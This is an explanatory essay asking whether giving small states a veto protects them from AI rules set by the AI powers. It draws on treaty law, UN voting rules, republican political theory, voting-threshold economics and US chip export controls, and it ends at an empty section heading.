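# Sovereign Equality and AI Governance: Do Small-State Vetoes Protect Against Rules Imposed by AI Powers?

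## What does sovereign equality mean, and when does it give a state a veto?

Sovereign equality is the principle of international law that all states have the same legal standing, whatever their size, wealth or power. Nauru has some twelve thousand people and China more than a billion, yet each counts as one state, and neither may legislate for the other. Lawyers have argued for more than two centuries over what the principle requires in practice. The same argument arises when governments discuss common rules for artificial intelligence, because so few of them can build the technology. The AI powers are the handful of states, chiefly the United States and China, that control the leading AI developers or the chips those developers need. Most other governments can only respond to what the AI powers build and decide.

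Lawyers distinguish consent to be bound from a veto. Consent to be bound is a state's agreement to take on a treaty obligation, and a state that withholds it exempts only itself. A veto lets one state stop a rule from being adopted for anyone. International law lets every state withhold consent, but it gives a state a veto only where the voting rules of a particular body create one. Some people hold that international AI rules should need every state's consent, since nobody can impose a rule on a weaker state that is able to refuse it, but this proposal conflates the two powers.

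### From Vattel to the Friendly Relations Declaration

The classic statement of sovereign equality comes from *Droit des gens* (*The Law of Nations*), published in 1758 by the Swiss jurist and diplomat Emer de Vattel. In the extract reprinted by the National Constitution Center, Vattel treats nations as "so many free persons living together in the state of nature", with no common superior. He argues that because men are equal by nature, nations, which consist of men, are also equal, regardless of their strength. *Sovereign Equality* (Koskenniemi and Kari, 2020) quotes his comparison, "A dwarf is as much a man as a giant", by which he means that a small republic is as fully sovereign as the most powerful kingdom.

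Vattel concluded from this that each nation is free to decide what it will do within its rights, and that no other nation may compel it. He had no reason to ask how nations should vote on a common rule, because Europe then had no standing assembly where they could vote. Stapelbroek and Trampus attribute the book's wide circulation in the 1770s and 1780s more to readers who wanted guidance on reforming small states' trade and foreign relations than to readers interested in war and diplomacy.

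In practice, states did not treat one another as equals. In 1793 the abbé Henri Grégoire put a declaration of the rights of nations before the French revolutionary assembly that would have given all their representatives equal rank, and the deputies declined to adopt it. The German jurist Georg Friedrich von Martens thought the scheme hopeless because, as Koskenniemi and Kari summarise his objection, the envoy of San Marino would never be the equal of the ambassador of France. The equality of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries also did not reach far beyond Europe. Vattel himself called the Ottomans a "savage nation", and the powers that met in Berlin in 1884–85 settled the terms of partition in Africa without regard for the equality of the peoples who lived there.

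The principle entered a general treaty in 1945. Under Article 2(1) of the United Nations Charter, the organization "is based on the principle of the sovereign equality of all its Members". The Charter contains no definition of the phrase. The General Assembly supplied one twenty-five years later, by which time most of its members were states that had taken no part in drafting the Charter. The UN General Assembly's *Declaration on Principles of International Law Concerning Friendly Relations and Co-operation* (1970) lists six elements:

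- States are juridically equal, which is to say equal before the law.
- Each enjoys the rights inherent in full sovereignty.
- Each must respect the personality of the others.
- Their territorial integrity and political independence are inviolable.
- Each may freely choose its political, social, economic and cultural systems.
- Each must comply in good faith with its international obligations and live in peace with the rest.

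None of the six concerns voting, and the last weighs against a general right of refusal, since it obliges a state to honour what it has already accepted. The drafting history is even stronger evidence against such a right. Koskenniemi and Kari show that the list largely repeats a text from the San Francisco conference of 1945, to which the drafters added only the right to choose one's own system. Developing countries also wanted the declaration to cover control over natural resources and equal participation in international institutions and multilateral treaties. The drafting committee kept only what commanded consensus, so it dropped both proposals, even though equal participation would have given states only a right to take part, which is much less than a veto.

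### What consent does in treaty law

The legal protection that sovereign equality gives states comes mostly from the law of treaties. Delegates from 103 states began negotiating the modern code in Vienna in 1968, and 110 states took part in the second session a year later, according to United Nations records. The preamble of the resulting United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) describes the principle of free consent as "universally recognized".

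Two articles apply that principle to states outside a treaty. Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state (a state that is not a party) without its consent. Under Article 35, a treaty can place an obligation on a third state only if the parties intend it to and that state expressly accepts the obligation in writing. The states that signed the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a political agreement between the Cold War blocs, included the same idea under sovereign equality, affirming each state's right "to be or not to be a party" to treaties.

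Article 34 keeps a treaty from imposing obligations on a third state, but the treaty can still affect that state in other ways. If forty states agree to sell advanced chips only to one another, a forty-first state cannot buy chips from them, even though the agreement places no duty on it.

Treaty law also requires that consent be free of some kinds of coercion. Article 52, in the text that AALCO (the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization) reprints, voids a treaty if a state procured it by threatening or using force in violation of the principles of the Charter. At Vienna, a group of mostly developing countries proposed widening the article to cover economic and political pressure, such as threats to cut off aid or trade. Other delegations feared that this would cast doubt on half the world's treaties, and the conference settled for a separate declaration that condemns such pressure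 but does not void treaties obtained through it. Under treaty law, a state has therefore consented to an AI agreement even if it signed because a stronger partner threatened its market access.

Customary law, by contrast, can bind a state that said nothing. It consists of unwritten rules that arise from what states do in the belief that the law requires it. Under the persistent objector doctrine, a state that objects openly while a custom is forming, and keeps objecting, is exempt from the rule once it has formed. In 1951 the International Court of Justice applied this reasoning to Norway, which had always resisted a ten-mile limit on the closing lines of bays. The objection does not stop the rule from binding other states. The doctrine is less useful to weaker states because no objection works against peremptory norms, such as the ban on genocide, and a state that won its independence after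 a custom had formed came too late to object to it.

### One refusal under different voting rules

Suppose a hundred states negotiate an AI treaty that requires each party to license every training run above a set amount of computing power and to halt any run that international inspectors judge dangerous. Ninety-nine states want the treaty, but one small fictional state, Maravia, refuses it. Whether Maravia merely exempts itself or vetoes the treaty for everyone depends on the procedure.

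| Procedure | Does the rule come into being? | Does it bind Maravia? |
|---|---|---|
| Ratification only | Yes, for the states that ratify | No |
| Majority vote on the text, then ratification | Yes, for the states that ratify | No |
| Majority vote in a body that Maravia has joined and that can bind its members | Yes | Yes |
| Consensus | No, for anyone | No |
| Security Council decision, Maravia without a permanent seat | Yes, if nine members vote for it and no permanent member votes against | Yes |

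Ratification is the act by which a state confirms that it accepts a treaty. If the treaty binds only the states that ratify it, Maravia can keep its own data centres out of the scheme but cannot affect anybody else's. But if the ninety-nine write into the treaty that it takes effect only once certain named states have ratified it, each named state can veto the whole treaty by not ratifying.

A majority vote can bind a state that voted no only if that state agreed in advance to obey the majority. Under Article 9 of the Vienna Convention, an international conference adopts the text of a treaty by two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. If Maravia loses that vote, it can decline to ratify and be no worse off than before. The General Assembly also decides by majority, with one vote for each member under Article 18 of the Charter, but on a matter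 such as AI it can only recommend. But if Maravia has joined an organization whose members agreed to obey the majority, and that organization later lowers the computing threshold, the new threshold binds Maravia even though it voted no. Its only remaining choice is to leave, if the treaty permits that.

Consensus means adoption without a vote when no state present formally objects. Unanimity requires every state to vote in favour, whereas under consensus a doubtful government can let a text through by staying silent. But a single formal objection stops the text, so Maravia now holds a veto. That veto applies only in this forum, and the other ninety-nine states can still leave and adopt the same text as a treaty among themselves.

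A unanimity rule favours the states that are content with things as they are, and these may not be the weaker ones. At the Paris peace conference of 1919, Japan asked for a clause on racial equality in the Covenant of the League of Nations. It later reduced this to a line in the preamble endorsing the equality of nations and the just treatment of their nationals. According to Koskenniemi and Kari, the Japanese delegates gradually won support from all quarters, but the proposal failed because support was not unanimous. Australia and the United States, which restricted Japanese immigrants' movement and property rights, were among the countries that could not accept it.

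The Security Council is where a small state has the hardest time blocking a rule. Suppose the Council determines under Article 39 of the Charter that unlicensed training runs threaten the peace, and orders all UN members to apply the licensing scheme. Maravia will usually have no seat, though it may join the discussion without a vote if the Council considers its interests specially affected. It has agreed under Article 25 to carry out the Council's decisions, and under Article 103 that duty overrides its obligations under any other treaty. Even if Maravia were one of the ten elected members, it could block the measure only if six other members also withheld their votes, leaving it short of the nine needed to pass. China or the United States could block it alone because permanent members have a veto.

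### Why equality does not entail a veto

The Security Council is an aberration if sovereign equality, properly read, entitles every state to the power that five now have. Hans Kelsen, the Austrian legal philosopher, analyzed the phrase in a *Yale Law Journal* article in 1944, while the Allies were planning the new organization. He argued that a sovereign state is subject to international law but not to the law of another state, so sovereignty is not freedom from all higher authority. Equality, he argued, means that states have the same capacity for rights and duties, so that the law treats them alike in like circumstances. Their actual rights and duties can still differ, since a coastal state has some that a landlocked state lacks.

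That definition doesn't require every state to approve every decision. A state that ratifies a treaty creating a court or voting body exercises its sovereignty and consents to that body's later decisions, including those that go against it. Kelsen's conclusion was the opposite of the one that defenders of the veto draw. As Koskenniemi and Kari quote him, he thought that an organization based on sovereign equality could keep the peace better than the League had only if its main organ were a court with compulsory jurisdiction. If states rejected even this as an affront to their equality, he saw no hope of real improvement.

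The weak point in Kelsen's argument is its reliance on advance consent. Governments that ratified the Charter in 1945 agreed to obey Security Council decisions on subjects nobody could then have imagined, including AI. Those that joined after decolonisation had to accept the Charter as it stood. One can fairly question how much protection such consent provides, but that is an objection to signing open-ended commitments and does not show that sovereign equality includes a veto.

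The Charter supports Kelsen's reading, since it proclaims sovereign equality in Article 2(1) but departs from equal treatment in several later articles. Article 23 names five permanent members of the Council, and Article 27(3) requires their concurring votes for decisions on all but procedural matters. Article 108 goes further than Article 25 in one respect, because it allows the Charter itself to be changed over the objection of an ordinary member, though not of a permanent one. An amendment takes effect for all members once two thirds of them, including the permanent five, have ratified it. The enlargement of the Council from eleven seats to fifteen came into force this way in 1965.

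Before the San Francisco conference, the Dutch government complained that the plan invited smaller powers to "perpetuate and legalise" their inferior position. Turkey wanted the General Assembly to have the final word on peace and security. The smaller states gave way because the great powers would not have joined without their privileges. At Bretton Woods a year earlier, governments had not invoked sovereign equality, and gave members of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund votes according to their financial contributions.

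Article 9 of the Vienna Convention partly supports an argument that defenders of the veto can make, that these are exceptions resting on express treaty provisions and that unanimity is otherwise the default. It requires the consent of all the states drawing up a treaty, except at an international conference. But for large negotiations, the kind at issue for AI, the default is a two-thirds majority. A state that wants a veto there has to win it in the rules of procedure, and it will need arguments other than its equality. Negotiators can also choose a middle course, such as a group veto, which lets a set share of a defined group of states block a measure together.

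### The same doctrine in the hands of a strong state

Every state, including a powerful one, is free from rules it has not agreed to. The judgment that lawyers usually cite for this was originally a victory for a weaker state, Turkey. Quimbee's *The Case of the S.S. Lotus (France v. Turkey)*, a brief for law students, sets out the facts. In 1926 a French steamer, the *Lotus*, collided with a Turkish vessel, which sank, killing eight Turkish people. Turkey prosecuted the French officer on duty, Lieutenant Demons, who objected that its courts had no jurisdiction. The dispute followed centuries in which treaties known as capitulations had exempted Europeans from Ottoman justice. Turkey had been free of those treaties only since the 1923 Treaty of Lausanne.

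In *The Case of the S.S. Lotus* (1927), France argued before the Permanent Court of International Justice, the League-era predecessor of today's world court, that Turkey had to point to a rule permitting its prosecution over a collision at sea. The judges divided equally, and the president's casting vote decided for Turkey. The court held that the rules binding states come from their own free will, so a court may not presume restrictions on their independence, and France had to find a rule prohibiting the prosecution. A state may not exercise its power on another's territory without permission, but it has wide discretion at home. The Lausanne Project (2022), a history site on the treaty and its legacy, counts the case among those that reaffirmed Turkey's standing in international law. Later treaties reversed the result for collisions at sea, and scholars dispute how far the presumption extends,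 but its core survives.

An AI power that requires a licence for every advanced chip leaving its ports is regulating within its own territory, and it needs no other state's permission unless it has accepted a rule to the contrary. Trade agreements contain some such rules, with an exception for security interests. The buying and selling states are equally sovereign, so the buyer may refuse to obey the seller but has no claim to the chips in the seller's territory. A veto over treaties therefore cannot solve the problem posed by chip export controls, because they involve no treaty for the buyer to refuse.

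A weaker state can reply by citing the UN General Assembly's 1970 declaration that no state may use economic measures to coerce another into subordinating the exercise of its sovereign rights. That might cover a licence granted only in return for political obedience, but probably not a plain refusal to sell. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice declined to treat an American trade embargo as a breach of the customary rule against intervention, and held that a state without a treaty commitment need not continue trade relations longer than it sees fit. Nicaragua still won on this issue, because the embargo breached a treaty of friendship and commerce that the two states had signed thirty years earlier.

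## What is the argument that a veto protects weaker states?

Because sovereign equality does not by itself give any state a veto, people who want one for AI rules have to defend it by its effects. They expect the AI powers to write rules for everybody else unless weaker states can stop them, and they expect a government that can stop a rule to get a better one. Stated so that evidence could count against it, their case comes down to four claims:

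1. AI powers make rules that reach other states without those states' agreement.
2. Weaker states have won better terms in the past by refusing.
3. A weaker state can afford to refuse, and its refusal stops the thing it fears.
4. The harm that vetoes prevent outweighs the good that spoilers block.

A spoiler is a state whose refusal stops a measure that most other states want, whether or not the state has good reasons for refusing.

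A defender of the veto needs nearly all of this to be true. If AI powers' rules rarely affect other states, a veto has little to protect them from. If a state that refuses a rule soon loses its supply of chips, its veto gives it no real protection. The defender could perhaps do without the record of past refusals, since AI may differ from trade or arms control, but the argument would then be purely theoretical. Even a veto that works as intended could do more harm than good if it also lets one government block a safety measure that protects everyone.

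Those claims are empirical. Political philosophy addresses why anyone should object to imposition, and its most developed answer comes from the theory of freedom as non-domination.

### Freedom from domination

This theory, which its adherents call republican after the Roman republic, holds that a person is free in making a choice only if nobody else has the power to interfere in it arbitrarily, meaning without that person's permission or control. The person is unfree even if nobody uses that power. A colonial government may treat its subjects well for decades, but they remain unfree because nothing obliges it to continue. Philip Pettit, the philosopher who did most to revive the theory, extended it to relations between states in *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010) and recast the argument in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*.

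A strong state can interfere in a weaker state's decisions by removing an option, by attaching a penalty to it, or by deceit and bluff. It might, for example, threaten to keep the weaker state out of an important agreement. Corporations can do much the same by threatening to relocate, and so can bodies that states create by treaty, such as the International Monetary Fund. Pettit's concern is for the weaker state's citizens, who control very little by controlling their government if an outside power controls it too. He does not think the domination of a state is bad in itself, since a state is only an organization. Laborde and Ronzoni argue in *What is a Free State?* that globalization has made the domination of states more common because it gives both states and private actors new opportunities to dominate them.

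The theory applies easily to AI. Suppose that the hospitals and tax offices of Maravia, the small fictional state from the earlier example, run on a foreign company's models, and that the company's government can order it to cut off the service. Maravia will think hard before voting against that government on anything, even if nobody threatens it. Its ambassador would therefore fail Pettit's test for freedom between peoples, which is whether their representatives can talk straight to one another, with nobody forced into "the mealy-mouthed tones of the supplicant".

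A veto seems the obvious remedy because it gives the weaker state a right, so that it no longer has to rely on the strong state's good will. But Pettit's reasoning about citizens suggests a different remedy. He argues that a free people needs a government that acts on terms that all citizens, or at least all who accept that they are not special, join in imposing on it. The government need not do what each citizen wants, because citizens disagree, but majority rule is not enough either, because some minorities would lose every time. If the same holds between states, freedom from domination requires common limits on what any rule may do to anyone, and a state could have that protection while losing particular votes.

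Pettit also limits the freedoms a state can claim. He protects only the choices that every people can exercise at once, which he calls sovereign liberties. These exclude "one-sidedly contributing to global bads", and his examples are harmful climate change and antibiotic resistance. If dangerous AI belongs on that list, a state that blocks a safety rule so that it can host risky training runs is not defending a sovereign liberty. A veto also gives a state power over others, and since Maravia could use its veto for any reason or none, that power comes close to Pettit's definition of arbitrary interference. He recommends that weaker states combine to resist stronger ones, since international bodies may themselves fall under the stronger states' influence.

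Republicans disagree about how much their theory implies for international politics. Tóth (2025), in *Why Civic Republicanism Remains a Statist Theory*, describes a decade of debate over whether it favours keeping the state system or integrating it more closely, and argues that both camps give too much weight to non-domination and too little to republicans' general bias towards existing arrangements. Non-domination gives weaker states a strong objection to dependence, but it does not determine which voting rule they should demand.

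### What the colonial record supports

Many developing countries remember being dominated through law. The legal scholars who study this domination call their school Third World Approaches to International Law. One of them, Antony Anghie, argues in *Imperialism, Sovereignty and the Making of International Law* (2005) that European jurists shaped the doctrine of sovereignty while dealing with peoples their governments meant to rule, rather than working it out at home and later extending it to the rest of the world. Nineteenth-century lawyers divided states into civilised and uncivilised and reserved full sovereignty for the civilised ones. African and Asian rulers therefore had no standing to object to conquest, though the same lawyers held that they could sign away their land.

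B. S. Chimni extended the critique to the present in *International Institutions Today* (2004), which describes the World Trade Organization (WTO), the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and similar bodies as the beginnings of a global state. He argues that this emerging state serves powerful states and international capital, and that it has taken over economic decisions that newly independent governments used to make. Gerry Simpson's *Great Powers and Outlaw States* (2004) focuses more on legal form, separating equality before the courts from equality in making law, and both from a state's equal right to exist and choose its own government. Simpson argues that the great powers have repeatedly written privileges for themselves into the law since the Congress of Vienna in 1815, and that this has harmed equality in lawmaking most. A veto for every state would restore equality in lawmaking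 in its strongest form.

This history gives weaker states good reason not to take an AI power's assurances on trust, but its support for consent as the safeguard is less clear. Colonial governments collected hundreds of treaties of cession, many marked by rulers who could not read them or could not safely refuse. States also ratified treaties to join the institutions that Chimni attacks. In both cases the weaker party had formally agreed. Consent protects a state only if the state can refuse without disaster and understands what it is signing. Governments short of technical staff may find the second condition as hard to meet as the first when the text concerns computing thresholds and model evaluations.

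### Local knowledge and bargaining leverage

Another, more practical argument for the veto is that a government knows its own country better than foreign drafters do. Officials in Washington or Beijing are unlikely to notice that a safety filter works badly in Yoruba, or that a data rule would close the firms that label training data in Nairobi. Drafters who need every government's agreement have a reason to find out about such problems. However, a refusal shows only that a government objects, and the government may be protecting a ruling family's business. Hearings, translation and money for technical advisers would bring out most of the same information without letting any government block the text. The veto adds an incentive to listen, which matters when drafters have held hearings and ignored them.

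The other argument is that a veto gives weaker states bargaining leverage. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI treaty is worth 100 to the AI powers and would leave Maravia, a hypothetical weaker state, worse off by 5. Under majority voting, the powers do not need Maravia's vote and have no reason to compensate it. Under consensus, Maravia can hold out for any payment between 5 and 100. But if the powers could sign a similar treaty among themselves, worth 90 to them, they would pay Maravia at most 10 to agree. If they could also punish a refusal by making Maravia lose 20, it would do better to sign without compensation and lose only 5.

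A veto is worth at most what the other states would lose by bypassing it. It also loses value as more states use it. If fifty weaker states hold vetoes, and each loses 1 from the treaty but demands 3 to sign, their demands total 150 for a treaty worth 100. The deal collapses even though everyone could have gained from it. Each government acts sensibly, because none can be sure that the others would lower their demands if it lowered its own.

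### How high should the threshold be?

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock built this trade-off into a general theory of voting rules in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They asked what share of the votes a self-interested person would require for collective decisions if he had to choose the rule before knowing which side of future votes he would be on. Their answer is the share that minimizes the sum of two costs. The first, which they call the external cost, is the harm he suffers when others adopt decisions he opposes. It falls as the required share rises and reaches zero at unanimity, because he can then block any decision that would hurt him. The second is the time, effort and concessions needed to reach a decision. It rises with the required share and climbs steeply near unanimity, because each of the last few voters knows that the rest cannot proceed without him.

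The numbers below, again invented, show the costs Maravia might expect over a series of decisions in an AI body of a hundred states.

| Votes needed | Cost of losing votes | Cost of reaching decisions | Total | Total if losing costs twice as much | Total if deciding costs twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 60 | 8 | 68 | 128 | 76 |
| 67 | 36 | 14 | 50 | 86 | **64** |
| 75 | 26 | 20 | **46** | 72 | 66 |
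| 90 | 10 | 45 | 55 | **65** | 100 |
| 100 | 0 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 240 |

On the basic figures, Maravia does best with a threshold of three quarters. If losing a vote does twice the damage, perhaps because the body can order a country to shut its data centres, the best of these thresholds rises to 90 percent. If the burden of reaching a decision doubles, because the technology changes while the delegates argue, the best threshold falls to two thirds. With these numbers, unanimity becomes the best choice only if losing a vote does more than seven and a half times as much damage as in the basic case.

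Different figures would give different answers, and unanimity could come out best if the last ten states were assumed to be easy to satisfy. The model does show how each consideration affects the choice of threshold. Higher stakes for the losers favour a higher threshold, and Buchanan and Tullock expected people to want near-unanimity for decisions that could strip them of basic rights or property. Urgency favours a lower threshold, as does a larger and more varied membership, which makes agreement harder. The same body might therefore want a very high threshold for inspections inside a member's territory and a modest one for reporting accidents.

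The model overstates the case for the veto because its column for the harm of losing votes counts only the rules a body adopts, not harm from its failure to adopt others. That is why the harm falls to zero at unanimity. Brian Barry made this objection in *Political Argument* (1965), and it applies to AI, since a state can suffer from another state's unregulated systems as well as from a bad regulation. The model also assumes that whoever chooses the rule could end up on either side. Maravia knows that it is weak and the United States knows that it is strong, so they would fill in the table with different numbers.

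### Whose consent does a government give?

Buchanan and Tullock wrote about individuals, and the argument from non-domination also starts with individuals. States are different because their populations differ greatly in size and many of their governments do not represent the people they rule.

The United Nations has 193 members, so 97 make a majority. By the UN's 2024 population estimates, the 97 least populous have roughly 280 million people between them, about 3.4 per cent of humanity. Giving each state a veto is more lopsided still, because the government of Nauru, whose twelve thousand people are about one in every 680,000 alive, could block a measure for everyone else. If the veto is meant to protect people from rules they did not choose, it protects some of them many thousands of times more strongly than others.

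A defender of the veto can answer that weak states are not always small. Nigeria and Bangladesh together have over 400 million people, and neither can shape AI rules alone. The United States and China together have a little over a fifth of the world's population, so rules that those two write for everyone are not very representative either. This is a good argument for giving populous developing countries more say, but a weaker one for giving every state a veto, since Nigeria would have no more power to block rules than Nauru.

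The objection from autocracy is harder to answer. A government that uses facial recognition to track its opponents may refuse a rule on surveillance because the rule would help its citizens. The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane develop this point in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), which first examines the view that an institution is legitimate if, and only if, states created it by consent. Buchanan and Keohane reply that many governments are illegitimate because they violate their own citizens' human rights, so their consent cannot make an institution legitimate. Once we accept that not every government's consent confers legitimacy, they find it hard to see why an institution should need the consent of every government.

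They then consider the most relevant defence, that requiring every state's consent stops strong states from exploiting weak ones, whatever one thinks of their governments. They answer that this gives "a legitimacy veto to tyrannies", which they consider too great a harm to accept. They add that weak states are the majority in multilateral institutions and generally have less to fear from powerful states inside them than outside. In an assembly where each state has one vote, a veto for every state would therefore also protect the AI powers, which are the states most likely to lose to a hostile majority.

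Buchanan and Keohane think the consent requirement is better when limited to democracies. They would presume an institution illegitimate if it lacked the continuing consent of democratic states that respect rights, but they would not let a single such state block it, since that state may be waging an unjust war that the institution exists to stop. They also think democratic consent is not enough to establish legitimacy. A weak democracy can hardly stay out of the WTO, because exclusion would hurt it so much, and consent given under that pressure does little to make the institution legitimate. Officials in international bodies make many decisions that voters could not trace back to a ballot. And rich democracies answer to their own citizens, who may care little about the world's poorest people. Buchanan and Keohane therefore add that an institution must not persist in serious injustices, and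 that it must do better than the available alternatives, have integrity, and remain open to outside criticism and revision.

Republican theory offers one reply to the objection from autocracy. Pettit held that only states that represent their people have a valid claim against domination by outsiders. *The Domination of States* (2016) disputes this, arguing that whoever dominates an unrepresentative state also dominates its people, at least in their basic power to constitute themselves politically. The people of a dictatorship would gain nothing if a foreign government decided their future in the dictator's place. This is a sound reason not to let AI powers dictate to autocracies, but it does not justify giving autocrats a veto, which would let them decide what rules other peoples may adopt.

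### If the alternative is rule by the strong

Defenders of the veto have a better answer, which concedes most of this. They can accept that small states are overrepresented and that autocrats speak for themselves rather than their people, but argue that nobody is offering a fair world assembly in exchange. If weaker states lose the power to refuse, they can say, decisions will pass to whoever has the chips and the money, so a flawed protection is better than none.

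The philosopher Thomas Christiano has developed the most careful version of this position. He holds that the interests of individuals everywhere are what ultimately matter, but that states remain central for now and international institutions cannot be legitimate without their consent. He then asks how the present system of consent needs to change. He calls his account Fair Voluntary Association. As Álvarez explains it in *Democratic Legitimacy, International Institutions and Cosmopolitan Disaggregation*, authority begins with the claims of individuals in an interdependent world and reaches international organizations through the consent of their states.

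The argument depends largely on negotiations being fair. Developing countries complained that rich ones bargained so hard in the talks that created the WTO that the resulting agreement lacked legitimacy. Christiano took the complaint seriously enough to look for principles for sharing out negotiating power. Besson, a scholar of international law, similarly holds that a democratic state's consent counts only if it is free, fair and informed, and respects political equality. A chip-importing country that signs an AI agreement a week before the export licences for its chips come up for renewal would have trouble meeting either standard.

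Consent also has limits on Christiano's view. Martí describes this view as a qualified defence of the state, in which sovereignty depends on pursuing certain morally mandatory global aims. Protection from a technological catastrophe could plausibly be one of these aims. If so, a state could properly refuse an AI safety treaty because the terms were unfair or the scheme would not work, but not because it preferred to leave others to deal with the danger. Christiano defends only the requirement that a state consent before it is bound, not a veto.

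Critics think even this view gives agreement too much importance. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, argues that international institutions can have some legitimacy because of the good they do, even if they are not democratic and do not rest on an agreement that states made under free and fair conditions. A body that reliably prevented AI accidents would then have some claim to support even if the AI powers had drafted its charter. Both sides can accept that fair agreements are better than unfair ones, but they disagree about what to do when only unfair ones are available. Weaker states negotiating over AI are likely to be in that position for some time.

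### How writers on AI use these ideas

Gwagwa and Mollema (2024) apply non-domination to AI rules most fully, in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. They wrote it shortly before UN members agreed the compact, a set of shared principles for digital technology. Following Pettit, they treat people as dominated when others restrict their choices arbitrarily and without reciprocity, whether or not the people notice. They also count unintended restrictions, as when a dominant foreign product makes it too expensive to build a local one.

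They identify two wrongs in particular. Cultural imposition occurs when everybody has to live under the rules and systems of a few powers, including the values built into them. They see this in the "Brussels Effect", the tendency of European Union regulations to spread to countries that want to sell into the European market. They object that countries in the Global South must comply or give up the trade, despite having no part in writing the terms, but they do not say that the regulations themselves are bad. Hermeneutical injustice, a term from the philosopher Miranda Fricker, occurs when a marginalised group's experience is left out of the common understanding. An AI system can cause this if it cannot process a language's nuances or recognise a local concept, as can a regulation that lists only the harms its drafters have encountered. The authors quote African scholars who fear that chatbots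 with assigned genders could impose foreign expectations on women, as colonial rule did.

Gwagwa and Mollema's argument stretches Pettit's theory. Pettit reserves "domination" for a power that one agent holds over another, and it is debatable whether the EU holds such a power over Kenya merely by setting conditions for entry to its own market. Gwagwa and Mollema's remedy is milder than a veto. They want governments to agree on which benefits and harms matter most, and on procedures for coordination and essential standards, while leaving room for different national laws. They use "consensus" to mean broad agreement that people reach by discussion and can justify to one another, and they do not propose letting a single objection block a text. They also expect a lack of international agreement to benefit mainly the countries that produce AI. If they are right, a veto that prevents agreement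 could deepen the domination they describe.

*The Politics of Inevitability* (Schoemaker, 2026) argues that weaker states can choose between AI blocs but have little chance to shape what any of them offers. Schoemaker looks at a fortnight in July 2026 when the UN opened its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American standards body funded by industry, and Xi Jinping launched a Chinese-led cooperation body aimed at the Global South. In the background was Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on chips, computing power and minerals that admits members on condition of political alignment. This lack of influence fits the republican idea of domination rather well, but a government with a veto in Geneva could not use it to block Pax Silica's terms of entry.

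Gillwald (2026), in *From Davos to New Delhi, Rupture of Global Order Tests AI Governance*, draws more directly on the postcolonial critique. She argues that the rules-based order never served all nations equally, so its collapse has caused less grief in the Global South than in Canada or Europe. She calls for reformed institutions in which sovereign states take part as equals, but her own example shows that a consensus rule may contribute little to that equality. South Africa chaired the G20, the group of major economies, in 2025 and wanted its work on AI and data to address inequality and development. The task force on AI and the working group on the digital economy were meant to produce ministerial declarations, but both ended with weaker statements from the chair that kept few actions on those themes. Gillwald blames American obstruction, the resistance of other Western democracies and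 the pursuit of consensus.

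## Which AI rules already reach states that had no say in them?

The case for a veto starts from the claim that AI powers make rules that reach other states without their agreement. The best evidence is American control over chips. Under a rule that the US government released on 16 November 2026, a locally owned data-centre company in São Paulo or Kuala Lumpur needs Washington's permission to buy the most advanced AI chips. Companies almost anywhere need Washington's permission to rent large numbers of those chips to Chinese customers. Brazil and Malaysia had no vote on the rule. Governments discuss AI in several forums, but none has any power over American export law.

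### Who is in the room

*Governing AI for Humanity*, a September 2024 report by a UN advisory body of AI experts, counted which countries took part in seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles, a statement by G7 ministers and the declaration of the Bletchley Park safety summit. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all seven. Of the UN's 193 members, 118 had joined none, and most of those are developing countries. The count does not measure influence, and most of the seven texts are voluntary. But parts of voluntary texts can end up in binding law. The European Union, for example, took the definition of an AI system in its AI Act largely from the OECD.

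The UN responded with the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, a notice from CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy. Weaker states can speak there but have nothing to vote on or veto, because the Dialogue produces only a summary that the co-chairs write. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) concludes that the process cannot bind the United States or China, and expects it to help most by making other countries' rules compatible.

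China has sponsored a rival body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries, including Brazil, Russia and South Africa, founded it in July 2026 with its seat in Shanghai, according to *Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?*, an essay from the South African Institute of International Affairs. Members have a voice, but whether they also have a vote or a veto depends on the charter.

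At their summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for serious incidents, according to the White House's account reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). No third state takes part, so if the two governments settle what counts as a serious incident, other states will learn the definition afterwards.

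| Forum or rule | Does a weaker state have a voice? | A vote? | A veto? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | Yes | No, the Dialogue only produces a summary | No |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Yes, if it joins | Only as the charter provides | Only if the charter requires consensus |
| US–China dialogue | No | No | No |
| US chip rule of November 2026 | It may send written comments on a rule already in force | No | No |

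### How American law follows a chip abroad

The United States controls chips through its Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. These regulations still apply after goods leave the country. Where they require a licence, a company needs one to ship a chip out of the United States (an export), send it from one foreign country to another (a reexport), or give it to a new holder or put it to a new use within the same foreign country (an in-country transfer).

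Taiwanese factories make most advanced AI chips, so many of the chips never enter the United States. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulates those through its foreign direct product rule, which covers certain goods made abroad with American technology or software, or with equipment that depends on them. A law-firm briefing in the National Law Review (2026) explains that a foreign-made chip covered by the rule remains covered after it is built into a foreign-made server. A Thai company that buys a server from a Malaysian assembler can therefore need an American licence, even if no American company took part in the sale.

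Other governments have disputed this reach before. In 1982 the Reagan administration used similar rules to stop European firms from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Communities protested that goods and technology have no nationality, and that international law does not give a state jurisdiction over people abroad merely because they hold its products. Washington lifted the measure within five months. Malaysia could make the same legal argument today, but the European governments were also large trading partners and military allies of the United States.

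### The caps that never took effect

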